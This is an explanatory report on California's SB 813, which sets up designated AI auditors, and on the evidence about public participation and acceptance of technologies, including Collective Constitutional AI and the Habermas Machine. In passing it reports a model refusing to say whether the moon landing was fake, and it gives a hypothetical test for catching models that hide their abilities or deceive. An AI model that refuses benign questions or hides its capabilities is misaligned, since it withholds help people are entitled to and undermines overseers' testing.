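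California's SB 813 initially offered developers an incentive to take part in private oversight but did not require them to. Senator Jerry McNerney introduced the bill in February 2025. The March version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), would have had the state's Attorney General designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", or MROs. Each MRO would write a plan for checking AI models and applications, including for risks such as biological weapons and AI that acts on its own, and then certify those that met its requirements.

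Despite the name, no group of stakeholders was guaranteed a seat on an MRO. The Attorney General had to consider whether an applicant was independent of the AI industry, but the applicant would audit its own board, funding and links with civil society. The Attorney General could accept or reject the applicant's plan but not modify it.

A certificate would have given developers an affirmative defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. Even if an injured person proved that a developer had been careless, the developer could defeat the claim by showing that an MRO had certified the product at the time. The only exception was for claims of intentional misconduct. The defence also covered companies that used the product. In the committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified driving software but sends its cars onto public roads anyway, and one kills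 a pedestrian. The family could not successfully sue the company or the software's developer for negligence.

Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, hoped to become an MRO and believed only a handful of others could qualify. A group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill because they thought AI was changing too fast for ordinary government agencies to regulate. They argued that independent experts could update their standards more quickly and would still be accountable to the state.

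### Who opposed the shield, and why

The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people, argued that the shield was unnecessary because courts can already consider whether a company followed a good industry standard. The group added that if an MRO's standard turned out to be poor, the shield would take away an injured person's rights for no good reason.

Three other groups, including the Children's Advocacy Institute and Tech Equity, objected that a company under commercial pressure could cut corners in training a model and still escape liability. Their example was an armed AI drone that accidentally brings down a passenger plane. They also thought legislators were giving a public power to private bodies with too little guidance on how to use it.

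The committee's staff added two arguments about incentives. Once a product was certified, its developer would have little financial reason to look for new dangers, and a company using the product might prefer not to know about them. MROs would also compete for customers, and could most easily attract developers by lowering their standards. This competition would be most harmful for severe risks, since a lenient certifier could profit for years before anything went wrong.

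Technology companies' trade associations also opposed the bill, despite the shield. The California Chamber of Commerce said that terms such as "heightened care" were unclear and that the Attorney General's office lacked the necessary technical expertise. The Chamber and TechNet, another business association, objected to the limited role for industry in the MROs. TechNet preferred to build on existing standards bodies such as ISO.

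McNerney agreed in April 2025 to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption. A court would assume that the developer of a certified product had taken proper care unless the injured person's evidence showed otherwise. The bill stalled in another committee in May.

### From private regulators to a state commission, and back again

In January 2026 McNerney brought the bill back without the presumption. The MROs had become independent verification organisations (IVOs), which a new state commission would designate. The Senate passed this version 31 to 7. TechNet now complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives", as quoted in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

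By June, the bill's design was much closer to multi-stakeholder governance. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists the planned commission's seven members: one representative each from a larger AI business, a smaller AI business, civil society and workers, an academic expert on AI safety, the head of the state's accountancy board, and the Attorney General. The commission would write minimum standards for complying with state law and advanced standards for developers who wanted to show that they did more.

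Business representatives would have had only two of the seven seats, so they could not have passed or blocked anything alone under simple majority voting. Encode, an AI advocacy group, worried about the Governor, who would have appointed most of the members. McNerney agreed to let the leadership of each house of the legislature appoint one member. The Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven people could know enough about AI in medicine, finance, transport and every other field. It pointed out that established standards bodies can call on thousands of specialists.

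The Chamber had a reasonable point about expertise, though the commission could have used specialist working groups and still made the final decision itself. In August 2026, legislators instead removed the commission from the bill, and with it the only seats that any version had reserved for civil society and workers. They gave the commission's remaining tasks to the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency. Successive versions of the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) record the change.

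| Version | Who would recognise the auditors | Effect of a certificate or audit in court |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney General | A full defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Attorney General | The court assumes the developer took care, unless evidence shows otherwise |
| January 2026 | New state commission | No special protection |
| July 2026 | State agency, using criteria from a seven-member commission | Relevant, but not conclusive |
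| Signed September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Relevant, but not conclusive |

The Assembly passed the final version by 67 votes to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), and nobody in the Senate voted against it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026.

### What the California law does

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) includes the full text of the law, below an outdated summary that still describes the commission. An IVO is an AI auditor that the Government Operations Agency has designated for its expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system or model. By 1 January 2028, the agency has to publish the criteria for becoming an IVO, the application requirements, and the procedures for suspending or removing one. It has to consider whether an applicant employs people with enough technical knowledge, manages conflicts of interest, and reaches its conclusions free of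 the audited company's control.

The audited company may pay the IVO at reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its amount can depend on the result, which rules out a bonus for a favourable report. A company can still hire a different auditor next year if it dislikes this year's findings. The law addresses this problem only in general terms, by requiring the agency to consider whether financial relationships affect an auditor's judgment.

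The agency must also set up working groups to help it identify standards and develop the criteria. These must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The law gives no reason for requiring competitors, but an engineer from one company may notice when a rival proposes a standard that suits its own products. Competitors may still all want a standard that is cheap to meet, and the safety experts could help guard against that. The agency also consults a longer list of parties "as appropriate", including consumer, labour and civil society groups. The agency makes the decisions, and no member of a working group has a veto. It must report the groups' findings to the legislature, so outsiders may be able to tell when it has ignored them.

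Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods and any changes in its funding or governance. It may black out passages to protect trade secrets or security, but it must explain why and keep the full version for five years. The law does not require these reports to include the results of individual audits.

A company can develop, release and operate an AI system in California without an audit by an IVO or anyone else. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, evidence that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive. Failing to follow such a standard does not by itself create liability.

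Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. It creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

### Why would a developer take part?

Opponents of the shield succeeded in removing it, which took away most of the bill's financial reward for developers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has a 2% chance of losing a $500 million lawsuit over its model, an expected cost of $10 million, and that an audit costs $3 million. A certificate that gave full protection would save nearly all of the $10 million, far more than the audit costs. If the audit is only helpful evidence and reduces the expected cost by a tenth, it saves $1 million, and the developer is better off without it.

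The shield was dangerous because it could weaken a developer's incentive to prevent accidents. With the same numbers, a $4 million safeguard that halved the chance of the accident would save an unprotected developer $5 million in expected damages, so it would be worth installing. A developer with full protection would save nothing and would have no financial reason to install it, unless its certifier insisted. For a disaster on the scale of human extinction, neither the shield nor ordinary liability would give the right incentive, because no court would be left to award damages.

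Developers still have some reasons to take part in voluntary audits. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that audits could build trust in AI and help address companies' worries about risk. She saw the laws as a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. OpenAI called the laws a step in the right direction but said it would prefer the federal government to require independent assessments. Developers that expect compulsory audits may want to try one while audits are still voluntary, and to help write the standards.

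Other governments may make audits mandatory. The Assembly committee's analysis describes a bill the Illinois legislature passed in 2026 that requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, and a draft federal bill that would require these developers to use a licensed IVO twice a year. If laws like these take effect, California's criteria could become a model for choosing the auditors. Until then, the developers most likely to volunteer for an audit are probably those that expect to do well in it.

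## Does public acceptance of AI depend on who has a say?

California's legislators removed the seats that SB 813 had reserved for workers and civil society, and the bill still passed easily. Many organisations would see a risk in that, because they expect people who help govern a technology to trust it more. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) reviewed guidance in which 16 organisations recommended involving stakeholders to increase public understanding and trust. One of them, the research institute Data & Society, wrote that "people trust processes they understand and influence". The claim is plausible, but the guidance documents offer no test of it.

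The claim is that people accept a risky technology more readily when they or their representatives had a real part in the decision. A fair test has to hold the decision constant, because people who get a say often get better terms too. If a town negotiates over a new power station and wins lower electricity bills, residents may accept the station more because of the lower bills than because they had a say.

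People accept a technology by using it, voting for it or not opposing it. Its legitimacy depends on whether they have good reason to accept it. A poor town might accept a chemical plant because it can't afford to refuse the jobs, but that gives the plant little legitimacy. The result of a fair vote is legitimate, though the losers might still refuse to respect it. Safety is a separate matter, since a fair vote can approve a plant with a faulty valve.

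People can also accept a decision without liking the technology. Someone who opposes nuclear power may put up with a reactor because a fair referendum approved it. Giving people a say could therefore make them more willing to accept the result, but also make the technology less likely to be approved.

### Experiments on fair procedures

Psychologists use the term "fair process effect" for the finding that people take bad news better if they think the procedure was fair. The finding goes back to 1970s research on legal disputes, in which people were willing to give up control over the decision as long as they could have their say first.

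In *The Process Matters* (2012), Krütli, Stauffacher and colleagues examined whether procedure also matters for nuclear waste. Participants ranked 11 descriptions of how Switzerland might choose a site for an underground repository. The descriptions varied in how much say local people had, how the authorities chose between suitable regions, and the outcome, including whether Switzerland built the repository and whether it replaced its old nuclear power stations. The researchers then calculated how much each feature affected the rankings.

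Among 53 volunteers, mostly students, the outcome accounted for 47% of the total importance and the procedure for 30%. Among 56 volunteers from outside universities, the figures were 48% and 34%. The researchers also estimated a score for every combination, with 5 as the average. For the second group, a fair procedure with a bad outcome scored 4.75, an unfair procedure with a good outcome scored 4.94, and a fair procedure with a good outcome scored 7.53. In a third study, with 83 student teachers, the procedure accounted for 45% and the outcome for 28%. But the researchers had simplified the outcomes and given them fewer variations than the procedure, which tends to reduce a feature's measured importance. The samples were also small, and the choices were hypothetical.

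Procedure mattered less in a larger set of experiments in Sweden. Political scientists ran 18 experiments with written scenarios, such as a ban on religious symbols in schools. In nine others, school classes received about $290 on average to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a celebration. The researchers varied how the group reached its decision and asked people how willing they were to accept and comply with it. Getting the outcome they wanted affected people's answers about twice as much as the procedure did. A direct vote increased that willingness somewhat, but it rarely mattered whether experts or elected representatives decided. People also tended to judge a procedure fairer when they liked the result.

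The Swedish team then asked 1,001 adults about a local ban on begging. Acceptance was not statistically significantly higher after a referendum than after a council decision. Most participants in the earlier experiments were high school students, and each experiment concerned a single decision. Fair procedures might still build trust in an institution over many years, which experiments like these can't detect.

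Hearing about other people's experiences may also make people more willing to accept a decision. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay (2026) built a system in which an AI interviewer asks people about their experiences of a policy issue and an interactive display presents their answers to others. In a randomised experiment, all 181 participants encountered decisions that went against their stated preferences. Using the display made participants see the decisions as more legitimate and trust the process more. These findings are about opinions, though, and people who consider a decision legitimate may still not comply with it.

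### Nuclear waste in Finland, Sweden and the United States

In Finland, a municipality can veto a nuclear facility on its land, and the national government can't override it. The council of Eurajoki agreed in 2000 to host a repository for spent fuel, parliament approved the plan the next year, and the waste company Posiva built it. Swedish municipalities also have a veto, though the government can override it in exceptional cases. Voters in two northern municipalities, Storuman and Malå, rejected a repository in referendums in the 1990s, and the Swedish waste company looked elsewhere. The council of Östhammar agreed in 2020 to host one.

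In 1987, the US Congress decided to study only one site, Yucca Mountain in Nevada, as a permanent repository for spent fuel from nuclear power stations. Nevada's governor formally objected in 2002, but Congress overrode him. The state kept fighting the project until the Obama administration abandoned it, and the country still has no such repository.

The contrast fits the claim, but the places also differ in other ways. Eurajoki and Östhammar already had nuclear power stations, which brought jobs, tax revenue and long experience of the industry. Nevada had none, and Congress wanted it to take other states' waste. The Swedish veto also worked partly by helping the company find a municipality that was already willing. Having a vote did not make Storuman or Malå willing.

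Consent to one project does not guarantee consent to the next. *Perceptions of justice influencing community acceptance of spent nuclear fuel disposal* reports a survey of 454 residents of Eurajoki and Pyhäjoki, the two candidates for a second Finnish repository. Neither community accepted the plan. Eurajoki, which had more experience of nuclear waste, expressed more mistrust and saw more injustice. Residents' views on justice and trust were related to whether they accepted the repository, but the influence could run either way. As in the Swedish experiments, people may judge a procedure unfair because they dislike the decision.

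### Did GM Nation? soften or harden attitudes?

In 2003 the British government sponsored a public debate called GM Nation? on whether farmers should be allowed to grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. The Open University reports 400 to 700 local meetings and about 37,000 feedback forms. More than half of those involved never wanted to see GM crops grown in the UK, according to FoodNavigator's *GM Nation?* (2003). The debate's steering board concluded that attitudes hardened as people engaged with the subject.

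The forms are poor evidence of that, because people who already objected had more reason to take part. The GM companies' trade body claimed that campaigners had orchestrated nearly 80% of the forms, an accusation the debate's chairman rejected, according to a press report reposted as Açık Radyo's *GM crops?*. Independent evaluators commissioned a survey straight after the debate, with a nationally representative sample of 1,363 people (Ipsos, *GM Food*). Only 36% opposed GM food (FoodNavigator, *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report*, 2004), while 13% supported it and 39% were undecided (press coverage on GMWatch, a campaign site).

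Ten small discussion groups offer better evidence of change. The organisers excluded people who knew a lot about GM crops or were involved in the controversy, and each group met at the start of the debate and again at the end. Participants who chose to learn more became more opposed, according to another report on GMWatch. News coverage between the meetings may have influenced them, and the sample was small. Still, the finding counts against the common hope that people will welcome a technology once they understand it.

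GM Nation? tested consultation rather than shared power, since the government had promised only to take the findings into account, according to *The origins of the debate* in the evaluators' book. Participants may also have had good reason to become more cautious, because the more they read, the more they noticed what scientists did not know. In the evaluators' survey, 85% of people thought too little was known about the long-term effects on health, and 79% wanted organisations separate from government to regulate GM food.

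### Whom do people trust to govern AI?

Americans give a similar answer about AI. In October 2026, Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Independent experts outside government and the AI industry came first with 48%, and a new federal agency came second with 33%. AI companies and an international organisation each got 21%, and 17% of people trusted none of the options.

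Trust in the existing institutions is low. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports a survey of 2,980 US adults that month. On data centres, 71% did not trust big technology companies at all to do what was best for society, and 59% said the same of the national government. Yet 76% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. In Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?*, a poll of 1,005 registered voters in January 2026, 63% lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Many people apparently want more AI regulation from a government they expect to regulate it badly, which may be why independent experts are popular.

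Poll results also depend on which answers are offered. In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* asked 1,001 registered voters who should oversee AI, and the reported answers did not include independent experts. The technology industry came first with 28%, ahead of state governments with 26% and Congress with 24%.

Most Americans want AI development to slow down, but not to stop. In an Associated Press-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Very few of the 2,051 adults in a September 2026 survey for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* wanted to stop it completely. In July 2023, 72% of the 1,001 people polled for Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) already preferred to slow AI down. None of these surveys asked about independent tests of AI models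 before release, so the support for independent experts is only indirect evidence of public opinion on such tests.

The aims of regulation seem to matter more to people than who writes it. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. Participants chose between two invented proposals at a time for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, came from either government or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation. They were only about 3 points more likely to choose it if it came from government rather than firms, though Brazilians slightly preferred firms. No proposal gave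 ordinary people a role, so the experiment did not test the effect of public participation.

People may also judge a regulator by the problems it works on. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argues that the public would not trust a body that neglected jobs, privacy and inequality and measured only what companies and security agencies fear. Navigator's results lend this some support. When people chose their two greatest concerns about AI, 44% picked safety and security, 35% picked the economy, and 35% picked effects on society, such as fake content.

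### Votes on data centres

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, usually need local permission, which gives some people a direct say. Polled opposition varies with the question and the sample. In August 2026, 75% of 2,045 registered voters opposed a data centre near their community, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll*. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* gave a lower figure that November. Politico's *Poll* (2026) shows a clearer trend, with half of Americans opposing a data centre within three miles of their home in October, up from 28% in January.

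On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 47 local measures on data centres. Lundry (2026) tracked the votes and reported in *Data Center Doldrums* that the side that wanted restrictions won 46. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% voted to overturn the council's decision to rezone some 546 acres for data centres, even though the developer's deal had reportedly already collapsed.

State governments have also intervened. New York's governor ordered a one-year pause on new facilities. According to TechRadar, Texas paused grid approvals in August 2026, and Governor Greg Abbott froze several pending projects until a required audit. Elected officials made these decisions, whereas the residents of Wilmington made theirs directly.

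Having a real say clearly did not lead these voters to accept data centres, but it is harder to tell whether they would have been friendlier if officials had involved them earlier. In Wisconsin, residents often complained that local leaders had not been open about their talks with developers, according to WXPR's *In a big way, data centers are underwater with the public* (2026). But Lundry attributes the results mainly to worries about household bills, which a better hearing would not have reduced. The one exception among the 47 votes also suggests that procedure was not voters' main concern. In Harwood, North Dakota, about 75% of 430 voters rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing before the approval of large industrial projects. The ballot text did not mention data centres, though, so some voters may not have made the connection.

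People who expect to benefit can be enthusiastic. WAMC's *As Westfield data center permit vote looms* reported that about a hundred trades workers turned up before a September 2026 planning meeting in Westfield, Massachusetts, to support a proposed data centre, outnumbering two dozen protesters. The developer had promised up to 2,000 construction jobs.

A local vote also gives people less control over AI than over nuclear waste. A town can avoid most of the risk from a waste repository by refusing to host it. Refusing a data centre keeps out the noise and protects the town's water supply, but the company can train the same model elsewhere, and residents will still have to live with the model's effects.

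### What else could explain acceptance?

Perhaps people accept a technology when they can see that it benefits them. The Swedish experiments support this most directly, though the results of the Swiss studies were more evenly balanced. The enthusiasm of Westfield's trades workers also fits, but it is a single case.

Trust in regulators may also affect public acceptance of AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites research from Taiwan in which people with more confidence in government and companies were more accepting of AI. Trust can be high even where the public has little formal say. A KPMG study reported by Axios in 2023 found that 86% of people in China had confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI, compared with 45% in the UK, though some respondents in China may have been reluctant to criticise the government. Taking part in fair decisions could also build trust,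 so trust and participation are not entirely separate explanations.

A good safety record probably also helps, but the evidence on AI is limited. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as riskier more strongly preferred rules aimed at safety. They compare this with nuclear energy, where dramatic events have changed people's views on regulation. A serious AI accident could therefore change opinion far more than adding a seat to a committee would.

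Finally, participation can organise opposition, because a public meeting brings critics together and a ballot gives them a date to campaign for. Udinmwen (2026), in *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S.*, reports that 90% of public comments on data centres at local government meetings were negative. People with a complaint are more likely to attend, but in this case the voters mostly agreed with them. If a project would leave residents worse off, such opposition is a good reason to give them a vote, even though a developer might count it as a failure of participation.

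Overall, the evidence suggests that acceptance depends more on outcomes than on participation. A fair procedure has some independent effect, and a veto can help a developer find willing hosts, but neither reliably persuades people who expect to lose. The case for giving affected people a say in frontier AI therefore has to rest more on legitimacy than on the prospect of public support. People whose lives a system could put at risk have a claim to influence over it, even if they use that influence to oppose it.

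No one has directly tested whether public acceptance of frontier AI depends on who has a say. Researchers could tell randomly chosen groups that the same safety rule came from AI companies, a government agency or a body in which affected people had a vote. They could also vary how strict the rule is, measure whether people accept it, and ask again after an accident. Until someone does this, claims about how much public participation would increase acceptance of AI depend on analogies with waste repositories, crops and school classes.

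## How can affected publics take part in technical decisions?

Many decisions about frontier AI involve both value judgements and technical questions. Organisers have to separate the two before they consult the public, because someone who has never trained an AI model can judge whether faster medical research is worth a small chance of disaster, but can't tell whether a test would catch a model that hides its abilities.

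### Which questions can the public answer?

People without technical training are well placed to say how much risk a given benefit justifies, who should bear that risk, and what nobody should ever build. The answers depend on what people value, and engineers have no special authority on that. A vote can't settle whether a test detects deception, because that depends on evidence.

Xiyue (2026) argues in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that a group of citizens can set out values in advance and later review whether institutions respected them. The group shouldn't diagnose a technical incident, because that takes speed and specialist knowledge, and the details may be dangerous to share. Xiyue suggests that citizens agree before any emergency on what officials may do in one, for example whether they may shut down a data centre that also serves hospitals.

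A technical decision is also partly a value judgment when it determines who suffers from mistakes. In a hypothetical example, a test catches 90% of deceptive models and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones, while a stricter setting catches 99% but wrongly flags 30%. Specialists have to measure those rates, but the public can reasonably have a say in which setting to use, because choosing one means weighing missed dangers against delays to useful products.

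The US formula for allocating donated kidneys raised the same difficulty. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how patients, advocates and experts helped replace it after complaints that it was unfair. Doctors can estimate how many years of life a transplant will add, but medical evidence can't determine how much those years should count relative to time spent waiting. The new formula weighs ten variables and took 20 years to agree on, a pace far too slow for frontier AI.

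### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lot, who study an issue and make recommendations. Organisers usually send invitations to randomly chosen households. They draw members from those who accept, so that the group matches the population in characteristics such as age, gender and region. Members hear from experts and campaigners, question them, and discuss the evidence in small groups with a trained facilitator. They then draft proposals and vote on them. Organisers often pay members because many people couldn't otherwise spare the time.

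Selecting participants by lot reduces the problem that affected the GM Nation? debate, where people with strong objections had more reason to attend. But people can still decline the invitation, and the organisers choose the question and the experts. Research on whether assemblies lead to better decisions has had mixed results.

In November 2025 the AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held a citizens' assembly on AI with the University of Geneva. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), 40 citizens from French-speaking Switzerland produced 20 proposals, and the organisers also surveyed 734 residents. The proposals focused on privacy, transparency and meaningful human control. The centre called the report a "compass" for policymakers and civil society, so its proposals were not binding.

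Even a politician's promise may not make an assembly's proposals binding. President Emmanuel Macron said he would pass on the proposals of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate "without filter", but he rejected some, and others became law only in a weaker form.

### Collective Constitutional AI

Online methods can involve more people at lower cost. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the American public to help write a "constitution" for a chatbot. A constitution is a list of principles that developers use to train a model, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment.

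The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults, representative of the population by age, gender, income and geography. Participants used a website called Polis to read short statements about how an AI should behave and vote to agree, disagree or pass. After 30 votes, they could add statements for others to vote on. Participants cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant suggestions, which left 275 statements.

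Polis compares people's voting patterns and puts those who vote alike in the same opinion group. In this case it found two groups, one almost twice the size of the other. The researchers then estimated the share of each group that agreed with a statement and multiplied the shares together:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

Multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement favours statements that both groups like. Suppose group A is twice the size of group B. If 80% of each group agrees with a statement, it scores 0.64. If 95% of group A and 50% of group B agree, overall support is still 80%, but the score falls to 0.475. The researchers kept statements that scored at least about 0.72, equivalent to roughly 85% support in each group.

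*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is still a kind of majority rule. The score protects a minority that Polis identifies as a group. But if a tenth of each group strongly opposes a statement that everyone else supports, the statement scores 0.81 and goes into the constitution.

The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public's emphasized objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more. The models did almost equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who compared them noticed little difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability. It was also more likely to answer controversial questions on which the evidence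 is clear. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

These results show that public input can change a model without making it less capable. But Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

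A technical judgment can also take a question away from the public. The moderators removed the suggestion that AI should report illegal activity, because a chatbot could not do so. An AI agent with access to email could, so whether it should is now a question about values.

Anthropic had no obligation to use the public's constitution in its products. In March 2024 the company said it had added one principle from the research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

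### The Habermas Machine

Polis participants vote on each other's statements but don't discuss them. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system called the Habermas Machine that helps small groups write a joint statement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of the system on questions such as whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16.

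Each participant first writes a short opinion in private. A language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each participant would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings, as in a ranked-choice election, and shows the group the top-ranked drafts. Participants rank these themselves and criticise the winner, and the system uses their criticisms to write new versions for another vote.

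In one experiment, the researchers compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six. One member of each group acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing statements the others preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement 56% of the time. They also endorsed its statements more strongly, even after the researchers adjusted for their greater length. Group members' views moved closer together when they used the machine, but not when they only read each other's opinions.

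The machine did modestly better than human mediators. Its larger advantage is speed, since it writes a statement in seconds. It also gave minority views at least their proportional weight, and somewhat more after participants had written their criticisms. Results were similar in an online citizens' assembly representative of the UK population.

But agreement doesn't make a statement true. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the machine does not inform participants and only looks for common ground among people who are already informed. Five people who misunderstand how an AI system works could agree on a useless safeguard. The philosopher Volpe, whose criticism appears in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), doubts that deliberation should aim for consensus. A group divided over whether to build superintelligence might all sign a statement that companies should "proceed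 carefully", which would hide the disagreement a government most needs to know about.

The experiments bound no one. The participants were discussing British public policy, and no authority had agreed to act on their statements.

### What came of OpenAI's grants

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) announced ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public help decide what rules AI systems should follow, and nearly 1,000 teams applied. The winners tried video discussions, chatbots that asked people to explain their values, and new ways of voting. One team, Case Law for AI, asked people to choose between responses to specific situations, such as a guest who won't leave an apartment. Using specific situations partly avoids the problem that people can agree on a principle like fairness but disagree about what it requires.

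OpenAI's review of its grant programme, *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), reports that one team's policy guidelines all won more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents. But in every session, a few people strongly objected to any restriction on what an AI assistant could answer, and they were outvoted. Some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, so online trials may understate opposition.

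OpenAI said it would form a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models. For its study *Collective alignment* (2025), published in August, about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to at least five prompts. The study compares their rankings with those of an AI model applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. They differed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

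Researchers used AI to help turn the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. Participants didn't vote on the final proposals, and the company said it was less likely to accept changes to the highest-level rules, which take priority over the others. Public input therefore affected the Model Spec, but OpenAI kept control of every decision.

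The participants also had no say over whether OpenAI should build more powerful models. They could only comment on how a model should respond to prompts the company had chosen.

### A global assembly on superintelligence?

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Yale political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's first digital minister, Audrey Tang, want the public to consider that larger question. They propose a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments.

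Landemore and Tang's argument depends on what kind of race AI companies and countries are in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two rivals each get 4 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Each does best by doing what it expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. The rivals need assurance more than punishment, and Landemore and Tang say assurance takes both verification and a witness that all sides trust. They doubt that evaluators engaged by the companies can reassure a rival government.

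The argument fails if one side would rather win than slow down together. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, the rivals would be in a prisoner's dilemma, and assurance would not help. Citizens could say what pace was acceptable, but even in a stag hunt they would have to rely on technical inspectors to inspect data centres and find out whether anyone was exceeding it.

The assembly is still a proposal. A related campaign, Citizens' Track on AI, calls for community assemblies and global citizen deliberation in international AI governance. In July 2026 it published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

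### Standing panels and funded seats

An assembly that meets once can't update its recommendations when a new model makes them out of date. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a standing council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve for two years. After three months of training, they would choose three constitutions from drafts submitted by AI companies, research organisations and petitions with at least 100,000 signatures. The federal government would buy AI only from developers that trained their models on one of the three.

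This would give the council more power than any of the trials gave their participants, because a company that ignored it would lose government contracts. Developers could still sell other models to private customers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would assess the drafts, and experts from government and industry would prepare the training materials. Council members might therefore depend heavily on the organisations whose products they were supposed to constrain.

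Other decisions are made by committees that spend years on technical wording. Civil society groups need reserved seats on these committees, along with money for staff time, travel and independent technical advice. Many groups that helped with the EU's Code of Practice had only one or two people to follow the whole process, so an unfunded seat might have stayed empty. Funding without a vote also has limits. The EU helps pay for ANEC, which represents consumers in European standards bodies but can only advise them.

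### Participation without power

Critics worry that companies use consultations to make their decisions look democratic. Sloane and colleagues called this "participation-washing" in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), and warned that developers can describe people as participants when those people only supply labour or comments. Delgado and colleagues found in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) that most projects consulted people without giving them much control over what developers built.

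The charge partly fits OpenAI's grants. For *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) interviewed members of several teams. Many had the impression that OpenAI was not very interested in the results, and some suspected that it already had a plan. Marci Harris of the civic technology group POPVOX said that exercises with nothing at stake were merely "market research".

OpenAI had made clear that the experiments were not binding, and its call for applicants cited a paper that warned about participation-washing. In 2025 it explained that it had not simply adopted the public's preferences because people judging one prompt at a time might approve a permissive rule without realising that someone could use it to manipulate millions. Huang and colleagues defended their trial by pointing out that every participant had an equal chance to speak and vote, and they published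 the data so that others could check their work.

These replies are a fair answer to the accusation of bad faith, but they don't answer the complaint about power, because a company can be sincere and still ignore whatever it dislikes. A company could state in advance which decision is open and promise to publish its reasons for rejecting any recommendation. A regulator could go further and let a public panel block projects it considers unacceptable, while still requiring safety tests for anything the panel allows.

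### South Africa's alternative AI Indaba

Some affected groups are not consulted and organise their own meetings. In November 2026 President Cyril Ramaphosa took about 300 South Africans to Silicon Valley, including officials, business people, technical experts and students. According to an open letter in Daily Maverick (2026), the delegation left out labour, communities, artists and civil society, although the president of the trade union federation Cosatu had joined Ramaphosa's visit to the US the year before.

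More than 60 people from over 35 organisations held an "alternative AI Indaba" in Johannesburg on 16 and 17 November. An indaba is a meeting to discuss important matters. The participants included data labellers, domestic workers, musicians and lawyers. They met in a former women's jail, which their letter describes as a reminder of what happens when others make decisions about people in their absence.

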